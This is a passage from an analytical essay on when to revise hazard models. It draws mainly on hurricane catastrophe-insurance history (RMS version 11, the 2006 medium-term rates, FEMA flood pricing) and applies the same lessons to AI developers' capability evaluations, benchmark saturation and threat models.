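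Claims costs can drift too, and ordinary claims may show this. If repairs after small storms regularly cost 40% more than the damage function predicts, the model's estimates for large storms are probably also too low. BRINK recommends comparing modelled losses with actual claims, after adjusting for inflation, changes in exposure and hazards that the model omits. The correction can also be downward. In one of BRINK's examples, a model may have overstated losses because it assumed that an insurer's buildings in Portugal were older than they were.

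The same comparison can't check the size of a 200-year loss, and Hurricane Andrew made that problem worse. Investigators found that builders had broken the building code, some designs were faulty, and shortages of materials and workers had raised repair costs. Small storms might have revealed the bad construction but would not have caused the shortages.

New science can also reveal a problem before a disaster does. In 1995 the hurricane forecaster William Gray believed the United States might be entering an active period lasting 20 to 50 years, in which intense storms would threaten once every two years instead of once every seven. An insurer persuaded by this should have given more weight to a high-frequency model before the next storm. In the example above, if the rival model's starting chance were raised from 10% to 50%, a single storm would then raise it to 80%. Insurers still had to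 judge whether the science was good enough, and that judgment became expensive when modelling firms adopted hurricane forecasts after Katrina.

Scientific findings can also take years to reach the people who need them. The 1994 Northridge earthquake set off an urgent search for other hidden faults under Los Angeles, and the US national seismic hazard maps included them in 2002, eight years later.

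### When AI tests become too easy

An AI developer has fewer disasters to learn from than an insurer, but it can test its product. The non-profit METR expresses the results of such tests as a time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. A longer horizon can make a threat model out of date. For example, a threat model that assumes criminals need a skilled human for a two-week job will be wrong once AI can do that job.

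*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes what happens when a test becomes too easy. In January 2026, Cotra, a METR researcher, predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

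The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test suite had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model passes nearly every task, which is called saturation, evaluators can tell that it is good but not how good. Saturation is a warning that a developer's evidence is out of date, even if its policy is still in force.

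Saturation makes it much harder to show that a model is below a capability threshold. Suppose a developer had set its threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 would be well under that, but 40 hours is inside the interval, so the developer could not confidently rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The developer would then need a harder test, stronger safeguards or both, even though the result would not show that the model is dangerous.

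Harder tests are slow and expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. It estimates that having two specialists attempt each task, to measure its difficulty, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the work of designing the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less.

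### How fast AI is improving

A jump above the trend can also show that a hazard model is out of date, though again one jump proves little. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that they have more recently doubled about every 3.6 months. That raises growth over a year from a little more than threefold to tenfold.

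Evaluators could not have told from Opus 4.6 alone which pace was right. Two and a half months of growth from five hours gives 6.4 hours at the old pace and 8.1 at the new one, and both figures are inside the 5.3-to-66-hour interval. Evaluators needed results from several more models.

In March, after seeing the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra raised her January guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but so far her January forecast looks closer than her March one.

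Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an analysis Epoch AI published in September 2026. In November, its newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. At the earlier rate, a gain of that size would take about four months.

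Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, including the index and METR's time horizons. Progress was about two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have focused their training. Threat models that depend on other skills may therefore be going out of date more slowly.

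The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a developer whose threshold is a particular time horizon could therefore be about four months early or late in recognising that a model has crossed it. METR may also have used more skilled people on its harder tasks. This possible bias has not been tested, and it could change the doubling time as well.

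In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that test scores exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compared time horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Much of that gap could come from the inference, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. But threat models concern real attacks, which are often as messy as real work, so a developer that used test scores in its threat model without adjusting them could badly overestimate the danger.

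### What incidents can add

A successful attack using AI would be the closest equivalent to an insurer's surprising loss. The developer in the earlier example expected 20 attempts a year and a 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, the same chance as for the storm. If the yearly chance were 4% under a rival threat model that the developer considered 10% likely to be right, one successful attack would raise that 10% to 31%.

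Failed attempts provide evidence much sooner than successful attacks because they are more common. Suppose the developer gives a 10% probability to a rival threat model that predicts 28 attempts a year, and then observes 30. If the attempts are independent and the developer detects all of them, the probability of the rival model rises to about 47% after one year. A developer that counted only successful attacks could wait centuries for equally strong evidence of the same change. In practice, the developer will miss some attempts, and better monitoring can raise the count even if attempts have not become more common. It should therefore record changes in its monitoring along with the counts.

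### Why test results arrive late

The lag between a change in the hazard and a change in practice consists of the time taken by detection, decision and implementation. Detection is late when it relies on tests of finished AI models, because researchers must discover a better training method and the company must train a model with it before evaluators can test the model and publish a score. Meanwhile, the researchers are already working on the next method.

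Suppose these steps take five months. When time horizons doubled every seven months, the best horizon would have grown about 1.6-fold by the time a result appeared. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows about 2.6-fold. Safety margins that allow for the delay therefore need to grow when progress speeds up, even if developers test as promptly as before.

Evidence from inside a company can show sooner that a hazard model is out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). The plausible range was roughly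 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought much of the increase came from AI helping with the research.

METR published its findings on November 5, within days of the end of the data period. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, outsiders could not check much of the reasoning behind the findings.

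Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first and third could change before a new model is ready to test, so they would give earlier warning that progress was speeding up. A developer would still have to work out what the faster progress meant for a particular threat.

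## Moving to a revised model in stages

An insurer that knows its hazard model is out of date has to decide how quickly to act on the new one. Much of the industry faced this decision on 28 February 2011, when the modelling firm RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model. RMS had last overhauled the model's treatment of wind in 2003. GC Capital Ideas' *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011), published by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, called the revision the largest in RMS's history.

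### What went into version 11

The biggest surprise was inland, where the older model had weakened hurricanes too quickly after they left the warm sea. A month after the release, RMS's chief research officer, Muir-Wood, explained that records from before 1990 are not detailed enough to show how storms decay over land. RMS therefore used weather-forecasting models to simulate hurricanes coming ashore, producing about 40 times as many storms as the historical record contains (Kistler, 2011, *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update*). The simulations showed how decay depends on a storm's size and speed and on the land it crosses.

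Claims from Hurricane Ike, which hit Texas in 2008, showed that buildings were also weaker than the model assumed. Much of the loss came from Harris County, where winds reached only 60 to 90 miles per hour. Roofs failed there at lower speeds than engineers and building codes had predicted, so RMS raised its damage estimates for weaker winds. Some insurers had also undervalued apartment buildings by up to 50% in their exposure data, an error that a better wind model could not fix.

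RMS rebuilt its model of storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. The older version calculated the surge from the storm's features at landfall. Hurricane Katrina had weakened to Category 3 by landfall, but its surge was as high as a Category 5 storm's because the water had built up earlier. The new version follows the storm across the sea. RMS also had to estimate "leakage", the flood damage that insurers end up paying for under policies that don't cover floods.

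Some coastal estimates fell because RMS reduced the wind hazard on parts of the coast and began to treat coastal buildings separately, as designers and builders there take more care over wind. Leader's Edge's *A Mighty Wind* (2011) suggested that Florida's tougher building codes were one reason losses changed less there than in Texas. One reinsurance broker told PropertyCasualty360 that the model "makes Ohio a coastal state", although RMS had not added any US states to it.

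For the portfolios RMS analysed, modelled losses typically rose by 20% to 100%. The insurance broker Marsh put the extremes at a 50% fall and a 300% rise. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's *Implementation of Model change and On Going Issues* (2012) reports that the 100-year loss for the whole industry rose by 51%, and that a loss of the old 100-year size became about 150% more likely. The likelihood rose by more than the loss for the same reason that a 40% rise in losses almost doubled the chance of ruin for the insurer with $1,000 million of capital.

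RMS published estimates of the changes before the release, but GC Capital Ideas reported that few insurers saw changes close to them. RMS had based the estimates on a database meant to represent all insured property. In Florida, that database gave heavy weight to the coast, while many insurers there also covered inland houses to balance their coastal ones. An insurer had to run its own policies through version 11 to learn how the revision affected it.

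### From the release to the January 2012 renewals

Reinsurance contracts usually last a year, and many US contracts renew in January, June or July, so a new model affects prices mainly in those months. RMS began describing its new methods to clients in spring 2010 and gave them figures that November. By January 2011 some reinsurers were already adjusting their prices. Guy Carpenter considered this risky because RMS had not finished testing. Prices for US property cover still fell by 7.5% on average that month because reinsurers had plenty of capital.

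The rating agency A.M. Best told Guy Carpenter in January that it would allow no grace period for companies at risk from the model changes. In March it explained to PropertyCasualty360 that if an insurer had not yet run the new model and its losses might rise significantly, A.M. Best would apply its own multiplier to the insurer's probable maximum loss. But it did not intend to downgrade companies automatically. An insurer could buy more reinsurance or present a plan to reduce its exposure.

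By May most insurers were still testing the model. Executives at large brokers described their clients as sceptical and in no hurry, according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). Ryan Ogaard of RMS acknowledged that adoption was taking longer than usual. Michael Kerner, an executive at the insurer Zurich, objected that his portfolio was essentially the same as the day before and only the model had changed. This objection is weak because a revision is supposed to correct the estimated risk of the same houses. But Zurich was still evaluating the model, and Kerner also had doubts about the model itself.

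Ogaard's impression was that A.M. Best cared more about a company's plan for managing the risk than about the size of the change. A.M. Best's analysts confirmed much of this in a late-May webinar reported by A.M. Best (2011). They said they began their discussion with an insurer from the model's output, and wanted the company's own assessment of how well the model suited its business. They had not changed any company's rating solely because of version 11, but they had given some companies a negative outlook, a warning of a possible downgrade, where capital had already been shrinking and the company's own estimate of its risk had changed.

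Under A.M. Best's interim factor, insurers gained little by delaying running the model. Because A.M. Best was also willing to accept a plan, they did not have to raise capital in a hurry based on a number they had not checked.

Reinsurance prices rose at the June and July renewals, but by less than the increase in estimated risk under version 11 of the RMS model. Guy Carpenter calculated that the price of US property reinsurance, relative to the modelled risk, was up 5% to 10% using an older RMS version and down 15% using version 11. It is hard to tell how much of the price increase came from version 11, because earthquakes in Japan and New Zealand, US tornadoes and other disasters had cost insurers about $70 billion in the first half of the year.

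By 1 January 2012, ten months after the release, reinsurers had fully built the new model into their pricing of US wind risk, many with their own adjustments, according to Guy Carpenter's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2012). Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, told PropertyCasualty360 that version 11 was not the driving factor in prices that many people had predicted. Guy Carpenter thought January prices depended more on how much cover reinsurers were willing to sell. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, moved more slowly and planned to wait until 2013 before using version 11 to set its industry loss figures, according to Insurance Insider's *Lloyd's readies for RMS V11*.

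### Conflicting accounts of adoption

In October 2011, Kistler of RMS told Leader's Edge that 90% of the firm's clients had adopted the new wind and surge models. The same month, Bryon Ehrhart of the reinsurance broker Aon Benfield told PropertyCasualty360 that he was not seeing widespread adoption in the United States.

They may have been counting different things. Guy Carpenter found in 2012 that many insurers rejected RMS's standard assumption about leakage and were uncomfortable with its five-year forecast of hurricane frequency. Others averaged version 11 with a rival model. Reinsurers generally did not switch on all of version 11's options either. RMS could reasonably count all these companies as adopters, but a broker counting only firms that had accepted the new losses in full would have found few.

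Ehrhart also made the substantive objection that the average annual loss in version 11 was twice the industry's actual average since 1992, after adjusting for inflation and growth in insured property. Twenty years is a short record when a few large storms cause most of the damage. But this record began in the year of Hurricane Andrew and included the 2004 and 2005 seasons, so it was not an unusually mild period. The comparison was a good reason to examine the model closely, but not enough to reject it.

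Model error was also large compared with the revision. Guy Carpenter estimated that the true loss could plausibly be from 60% to 190% of a model's figure nationally, and from 25% to 430% in a small area, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (2011). The 51% rise in the industry's 100-year loss was within the national range, but it still wasn't safe to ignore, because an insurer should use the better estimate even when both are uncertain.

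Later events partly supported the doubters. In 2013 RMS announced version 13, which generally lowered modelled losses, though RMS said it was neither a rebuild nor a redo of version 11. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2013), RMS now expected fewer hurricanes to reach land over the next five years and thought insurers had become better at preventing leakage. RMS had therefore revised two of the assumptions that insurers had resisted. An insurer that had accepted the inland wind estimates but held back on frequency and leakage had less to reverse than one that had accepted everything.

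Others complained that insurers had gone too far. In May 2012 Wayne Forest, president of a trade association for managing general agents, which underwrite policies on behalf of insurers, told PropertyCasualty360 that version 11 was leading insurers to turn down business that had been profitable for years. Past profit is weak evidence about rare storms. Forest had a stronger objection, that a computer program was replacing underwriters' judgment. A.M. Best treated the model's figure as open to discussion, so an insurer that dropped a customer because of the standard output alone was being stricter than its rating agency.

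### Running both models, averaging and loading

The simplest way to manage the transition is to run the old and new versions on the same policies. Staff can then change one part at a time, such as the rate of inland decay, and see how much of the increase comes from it. Lloyd's *Validation of External CatModels illustrative example for US Windstorm* uses version 11 as a worked example of how to check a purchased model before relying on it.

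Checks like these can uncover problems in the insured's own data. *Forecast Uncertain* (Aschkenasy, 2013) described how version 11 raised the probable maximum loss of Miami-Dade County's public schools from nearly $900 million to almost $1.9 billion. The school district had described its buildings using a general insurance coding system. When engineers recoded them with RMS's categories, the estimate fell by close to $1 billion. Premiums fell by much less, according to the district's broker. The older model might also have given a lower figure with the better codes, so the revision may still have affected the schools' estimate.

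Averaging lets an insurer give weight to both versions. Take the insurer with $1,000 million of capital and a 0.5% tolerance for ruin, whose modelled losses rise by 40%. With x in millions of dollars, the chance of losing more than x is about 5,000/x² in the old model and 9,800/x² in the new one. Equal weights give

P(L > x) = ½ × 5,000/x² + ½ × 9,800/x² = 7,400/x²

The averaged chance of ruin equals 0.5% when x is about 1,217, so the insurer needs $1,217 million of capital, compared with $1,400 million under the new model alone. It could instead average the two 200-year losses, $1,000 million and $1,400 million, and hold $1,200 million. RMS's *Will it Blend?* (2013) describes both methods. Averaging the probabilities fits this insurer better because its tolerance is a probability. With $1,200 million, the averaged chance of ruin is 0.51%, slightly over the limit.

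Weighting the two versions equally assumes they are equally likely to be right. That could be reasonable for models from two competing firms, but it is harder to defend for two versions from the same firm when the newer one corrects a known error. An insurer that is 90% confident in the new version should hold $1,365 million. Latchman (2014), writing for the rival modelling firm AIR, warned that blending a good model with a poor one makes the result worse. Guy Carpenter (2011) pointed out that models also share errors because all the firms rely on much the same historical record.

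A.M. Best took a straight average when an insurer supplied results from several models, but accepted other weights if the insurer could justify them, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society (2015). Florida's insurance regulator did not allow insurers to blend model results in rate filings, while some companies elsewhere used a 50/50 blend (Casualty Actuarial Society slides, 2013).

Averaging the old and new models only delays the change if the insurer already believes the new one. The same is true if it plans from the start to raise the new model's weight to 100% over several years, whatever the evidence shows, because the weights then follow a timetable and don't reflect its confidence in either model. If the new model is right, an insurer with $1,217 million has a 0.66% chance of ruin each year, about a third higher than its board agreed to.

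A loading is a percentage that an insurer adds to a model's output for something it thinks the model misses. A.M. Best's interim factor worked this way. According to *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (Nakada, 2011), many companies had also added loadings to the previous RMS version and needed to reduce or remove them when they switched. Suppose an insurer thought its model underestimated inland losses, so it added 20% to a 200-year loss of $1,000 million, giving $1,200 million. If a new version corrects the inland losses and gives $1,400 million, the insurer's estimate has risen by $200 million. If the insurer keeps the 20% loading, it will correct for inland losses twice and arrive at $1,680 million.

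Companies can make a transition smoother by adding loadings early, as Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Change* recommends. New science or claims data may point to a change years before the modelling firm finishes its update, and an insurer that adjusts then will find the new version closer to what it already assumes. Early adjustment may also help explain the mild price effects in 2012, since some reinsurers had thought the older models' estimates were too low and were already charging more.

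### Capped annual steps

An insurer can also accept the new model immediately and phase in its response. The table shows how much added risk the $1,000 million insurer would take on by doing this if the new model is right.

| Response | Chance of ruin in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise capital to $1,400 million at once | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| Hold $1,217 million for two years, then $1,400 million | 0.66% | 0.66% | 0.50% | 1.8% |
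| Raise capital in three equal yearly steps, starting now | 0.76% | 0.61% | 0.50% | 1.9% |
| Wait two years, then raise it to $1,400 million | 0.98% | 0.98% | 0.50% | 2.4% |

Most of the benefit of acting quickly comes from the early increases in capital. Raising capital in three equal steps removes more than half of the extra risk the insurer would run by waiting. Temporary reinsurance could cover the remaining gap while the insurer raises the money.

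The US government is moving flood insurance to new prices in capped steps, on a much longer timetable. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the National Flood Insurance Program, which for decades based its prices largely on flood zones. In October 2021 FEMA introduced Risk Rating 2.0, which bases prices on each property's estimated flood risk. New customers paid the full price for their risk from the start, but federal law limits yearly increases for most existing customers to 18%.

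At that rate, a policy whose price must double takes five years to reach the full rate. One that needs a 300% increase takes nine, according to the Society of Actuaries' *The NFIP*. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that in December 2022 about a third of policies were at the full rate and 9% needed an increase of more than 300%. It expected 95% to reach the full rate by 2037. By then, premiums would have fallen short of the risk by a total of $26.7 billion, according to Cackley's *Flood Risk Mitigation* (2026).

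Neptune Flood's *The $2.6+ Billion That Remains* (2026) found that about 56% of policies had reached the full rate by June 2026. The remaining discounts were worth $2.6 billion a year, and Neptune Flood expected them to total another $10 billion to $13 billion before they end in the late 2030s. The company sells private flood insurance in competition with the programme, but it used FEMA's policy data.

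These calculations assume that the full rates stay constant. If they rose by 5% a year, a policy needing a 300% increase would take 12 years to catch up instead of nine. If they rose by 18% a year, it would never catch up. A cap is therefore a poor choice for a hazard that grows quickly, unless the organisation can raise the cap too.

No fund covers the shortfall in the meantime. It does not appear in the federal budget and shows up only when the programme has to borrow from the Treasury after a flood, Insurance Journal reported. FEMA has borrowed about $38.5 billion since 2005. It would have to repay the debt from the premiums of current and future policyholders, so later customers would pay for earlier discounts. Taxpayers carry the risk that FEMA cannot repay. The discounts are also badly targeted. By Neptune Flood's count, second homes, rentals and businesses hold 28% of the policies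 but receive 42% of the discount money.

The cap protects households from sudden price rises. FEMA calculates the full rate for each property, so the gap between the capped and full rates is known. In 2023, GAO recommended that Congress replace the cap with direct help for people who cannot afford their premiums. This would put the cost in the budget and let everyone else move to the full rate sooner. Congress had not done so by February 2026.

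### When delay is checking and when it is avoidance

Much of the delay over version 11 was justified. RMS's advance estimates were unreliable for individual companies, and small differences in data on the number of storeys could greatly change the surge results. An insurer facing such problems needed months to investigate them. The delay was prudent if the insurer knew what it was testing and when it would finish, and held extra protection in the meantime.

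Catastrophe bonds are a less flattering example. Investors in these bonds receive a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Version 11 roughly doubled the expected losses on US hurricane bonds. Some issuers switched to another firm's model, and many that relied on RMS issued no bonds for the 2011 hurricane season, according to Nakada, who worked for RMS. Artemis' *AIR Worldwide dominates catastrophe bond risk modelling in 2011* also reported a large shift of business between modelling firms. Issuers had a legitimate worry, since nobody knew how investors would price a bond under the new model, but choosing a different model because it gives a lower figure does not reduce the risk.

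Rating agencies made switching more attractive when Standard & Poor's downgraded 11 bonds and A.M. Best downgraded one, all originally modelled by RMS. Nakada pointed out that two identical bonds could now have different ratings because their issuers had used different modelling firms.

Investors, meanwhile, barely changed their prices. Under the older model, they followed a rule of thumb of twice the expected loss plus 5%, so a bond with an expected loss of 1% a year paid about 7% above a safe interest rate. Version 11 put the same bond's expected loss at 2%, and investors still accepted about 7%, which implies a new rule of the expected loss plus 5%. Nakada argued that the old prices had included a cushion for errors in the models. That is plausible, but absorbing one revision leaves a smaller cushion for the next.

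Liberty Mutual Reinsurance observed that companies take one to two years to adopt a model that raises their estimated losses but immediately adopt one that lowers them. This is one reinsurer's impression, not a survey, but the incentive is obvious. Such a difference in speed is the clearest sign of avoidance, because checking a model takes about as long whether it raises or lowers the estimate. If revisions raise estimates as often as they lower them, a company that delays only the increases will hold too little capital on average. An insurer can guard against this by setting its timetable for testing and adoption before it runs the new model. RMS's clients had almost a year to do so.

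## Avoiding overcorrection after a shock

Eight hurricanes hit Florida in 2004 and 2005, and RMS forecast that the next five years would be worse than average. In 2006, the market adopted a large increase in loss estimates before RMS had finished the model that contained it. Premiums rose and insurers dropped customers, but very few hurricanes then reached the United States. When RMS raised its loss estimates again in 2011, insurers took more time to respond.

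Overcorrection means revising further than the evidence available at the time justified, so the quiet years are not enough to tell whether the industry overcorrected. Unusual weather can follow a sound forecast too.

### The five-year rates

Hurricane models traditionally assumed that storms would occur as often as they had on average since about 1900. *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007) explains why RMS, where all three worked, stopped relying on that average. Hurricane activity seems to come in phases that last for decades. From 1995 to 2005 the Atlantic averaged 4.1 major hurricanes a year (Category 3 or above, with winds of at least 111 miles per hour), compared with 2.7 since 1950. A long-term average is therefore too low in a busy phase and too high in a quiet one. RMS chose five-year forecasts,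 which it called medium-term rates, because forecasts for a single season change too much to use in annual contracts and forecasts for 10 or 20 years are less accurate.

Relying on recent years has a drawback too, because a short record gives a less precise average. In *Year ahead prediction of US landfalling hurricane numbers*, Jewson, Casey and Penzer looked for the best combination of a long and a short record. A sequel with the same title put the long-run average at 1.72 US landfalls a year, with a random error of 0.13. But if the future resembles 1995 to 2005, that average is too low by 0.56. The 11-year average would then be unbiased, but its random error is about 0.46 because it covers so few storms. An even mix of the two would have a total error of about 0.4, which is lower than either alone. This comparison assumes that the recent climate will continue. If the busy years were partly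 chance, the long record deserves more weight.

In October 2005, RMS asked four hurricane scientists in Bermuda to each judge how likely various US landfall rates were. They agreed that Atlantic hurricane activity would stay high for at least another 10 to 15 years. RMS averaged their answers and got 2.1 US hurricane landfalls a year instead of 1.7, and 0.9 major ones instead of 0.66. As a check, RMS multiplied the 3.9 major hurricanes a year that the panel expected in the whole Atlantic by 27%, the average share that reach the US coast at that strength, and got about one a year. However, only about 10% had done so between 1995 and 2003, so the check works only if the share returns to its average.

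*Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), a Sarasota Herald-Tribune investigation, described a much less orderly meeting. "We were just winging it," said Jim Elsner, one of the four scientists. He had wanted to discuss where the storms would go, because his research suggested they would shift north towards the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time. By 2010 two of the four no longer supported the estimates, while a third, Tom Knutson, said he would give the same answer again.

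The two accounts also disagree about the estimates. St. John wrote that they were similar only in being above the historical average, whereas Lonfat and colleagues reported a spread of less than 5% for major hurricanes. Even if the spread was that small, the four estimates weren't independent, because the four people had just spent an afternoon discussing the same data. In October 2006, RMS consulted a panel of seven, including three of the original four, and got almost the same result. Claims Journal (2006) reported that RMS then reaffirmed the forecast, although no hurricane had made landfall in the United States that year.

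The new rates, which RMS announced in March 2006, raised modelled average annual losses by 40% in Florida, the Gulf Coast and the Southeast, and by 25% to 30% further north, according to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006). Losses at return periods of 50 to 100 years generally rose by only 15% to 25%. The earlier example of the insurer with $1,000 million of capital shows why, since a 40% increase in event frequency raised the capital it needed by only 18%.

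### Prices and policyholders

According to St. John, at least half a dozen reinsurers were pricing contracts on the new numbers by January 2006, four months before the finished model was released. Guy Carpenter's *The World Catastrophe Reinsurance Market* (2006) reported that US catastrophe reinsurance prices rose by 76% that year, compared with 2% outside the United States and Mexico.

Prices rose by much more than modelled losses did, so the change in the model can't account for the whole increase. Guy Carpenter also listed the record losses of 2005 and stricter rating agencies among the causes. It ruled out a shortage of capital, because reinsurers had attracted more than $20 billion of new money after the storms and had more capital overall than before.

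A.M. Best adopted the five-year view of hurricane risk and made its stress test stricter at about the same time. The test checks whether an insurer could survive a second catastrophe soon after a first, and A.M. Best raised the second hurricane from a 50-year loss to a 100-year loss. On the loss curve of the insurer with $1,000 million of capital, that change alone raises the second hurricane's loss from $500 million to $707 million. Adding a 40% increase in storm frequency brings it to $837 million. In this example, most of the 67% increase comes from the stricter test, which is a change of tolerance, and the rest comes from the new hazard estimate.

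St. John wrote that RMS's model change left the industry $82 billion short of the money it needed. But that figure came from using the new model in A.M. Best's test, so the tougher test probably accounts for part of the gap.

In Florida, State Farm added $1.5 billion to its estimate of potential hurricane losses to account for the higher hurricane frequency. It bought more reinsurance and raised its rates by 47%. Allstate increased its loss estimates by 41% and asked the state for a 22% rate increase. *Sarasota Herald-Tribune, by Paige St. John* (The Pulitzer Prizes) reports that insurers cancelled or declined to renew 2.2 million Florida homeowners' policies from 2005 to 2008. The average premium rose from $850 in 2003 to $1,458 in June 2010. St. John accepts that Floridians would have paid more even without the new model, because Katrina had convinced insurers that hurricanes were getting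 worse.

### What five quiet years prove

RMS's rates implied that about eleven hurricanes would strike the United States from 2006 to 2010. Four did, none of them major and none in Florida. Karen Clark, who had by then left AIR, compared the forecasts with the outcome, and her final figures are in Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*.

| | Insured US hurricane losses, 2006–2010 |
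|---|---|
| AIR's forecast | $60.4 billion |
| EQECAT's forecast | $68.2 billion |
| RMS's forecast | $67.2 billion |
| Long-run average | $50 billion |
| Actual | $15.2 billion |

Actual losses were also far below the long-run average that Clark preferred, so every model did poorly over the period. Pielke (2011) quotes her conclusion that the models had not shown "any skill" in projecting near-term losses. That is true, but five years is too short for a model to show much skill even if it has some.

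Clark had been more cautious in Risk Management (2009), where she wrote that three years were too few for a definitive conclusion. Her landfall comparison there was a little unfair to RMS, because she applied its 40% increase in losses to the number of storms. This gave 2.4 landfalls a year, while the Bermuda panel had expected 2.1. She did say that her numbers were approximations.

To see how much the quiet years should count, suppose the true rate of major US landfalls is either 0.6 or 0.84 a year, close to RMS's old and new rates. If landfalls occur independently at a rate of λ a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt).

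| Years without a major landfall | Chance if the rate is 0.6 | Chance if the rate is 0.84 | Ratio in favour of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 43% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 3.3 to 1 |
| 11 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 14 to 1 |

Five quiet years are evidence against RMS's forecast of the higher rate, but they don't refute it. They are surprising at either rate, but 3.3 times as likely at the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 77%. Someone who was 80% confident in the higher rate should now be 55% confident in it.

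No major hurricane struck the US mainland between Wilma in October 2005 and Harvey in August 2017, a gap that contains eleven complete seasons. People single out this period because it was quiet, so the ratio of 14 to 1 overstates the evidence from those seasons.

The same arithmetic applies to the evidence RMS had in 2005. There were about ten major landfalls in the 11 years from 1995 to 2005, or 0.9 a year, which favours the higher rate by only about 2 to 1. That period also starts when the busy phase began, so the ratio overstates the support for the higher rate. The landfall record alone never supported a confident switch, so RMS's case depended on the warmer ocean and the larger number of storms forming in it.

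### The modellers' defence

RMS told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that Clark had misunderstood the model's purpose, which was to estimate an average annual rate, not to predict how many hurricanes would make landfall in a particular five years. The distinction is sound, but any rate implies a probability for each possible count, so five years of landfalls are still a weak test of it. RMS also described its forecast as rolling. Each update replaces the previous forecast before that forecast's five years are up, so a forecast gets a full test only if someone goes back to the original numbers.

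David Smith of EQECAT pointed out in the same article that US hurricane losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion if the count starts in 2004. The difference shows how unstable short averages are. The forecasts of $12 billion to $13 billion look reasonable over the longer period, but this is weak evidence for them, because the storms of 2004 and 2005 prompted the forecasts and can't also be used to test them.

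The defence's strongest point is that the Atlantic did stay warm and fairly active, but the storms mostly missed the United States. By Clark's count, 19 hurricanes formed from 2006 to 2008, compared with an average of 17.7, and 2010 was close to a record season.

That could be luck, but AIR Worldwide's *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk* offers another explanation. It argues that unusual warmth in the Atlantic accounts for less than 1% of the variation in US landfalls, while steering winds that nobody can predict more than a few days ahead account for about 80% of the variation in storm tracks. Some evidence also suggests that when the water is warm, storms form further east and are more likely to curve away from the coast. If so, RMS was right about the ocean but wrong to assume that the usual share of storms would come ashore. AIR was a competitor, and its own 2006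 forecast had also raised estimated losses by 40%. But it told clients at the time that its standard model was more credible, and in 2007 it stopped forecasting hurricane activity.

The record since 2006 favours the lower rate by about 5 to 1, even with the heavy seasons since 2017 that defenders can also cite. Ten major hurricanes struck the US mainland from 2017 to 2024, starting with Harvey and Irma and ending with Helene and Milton, and none did in 2025 or 2026. Those ten years alone favour the higher rate by about 2.6 to 1, but the eleven seasons before them were quiet. The later storms also do little to vindicate RMS's first forecast, which ended in 2010, or its forecast for 2017 to 2021, which was slightly below average.

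### Telling overcorrection from bad luck

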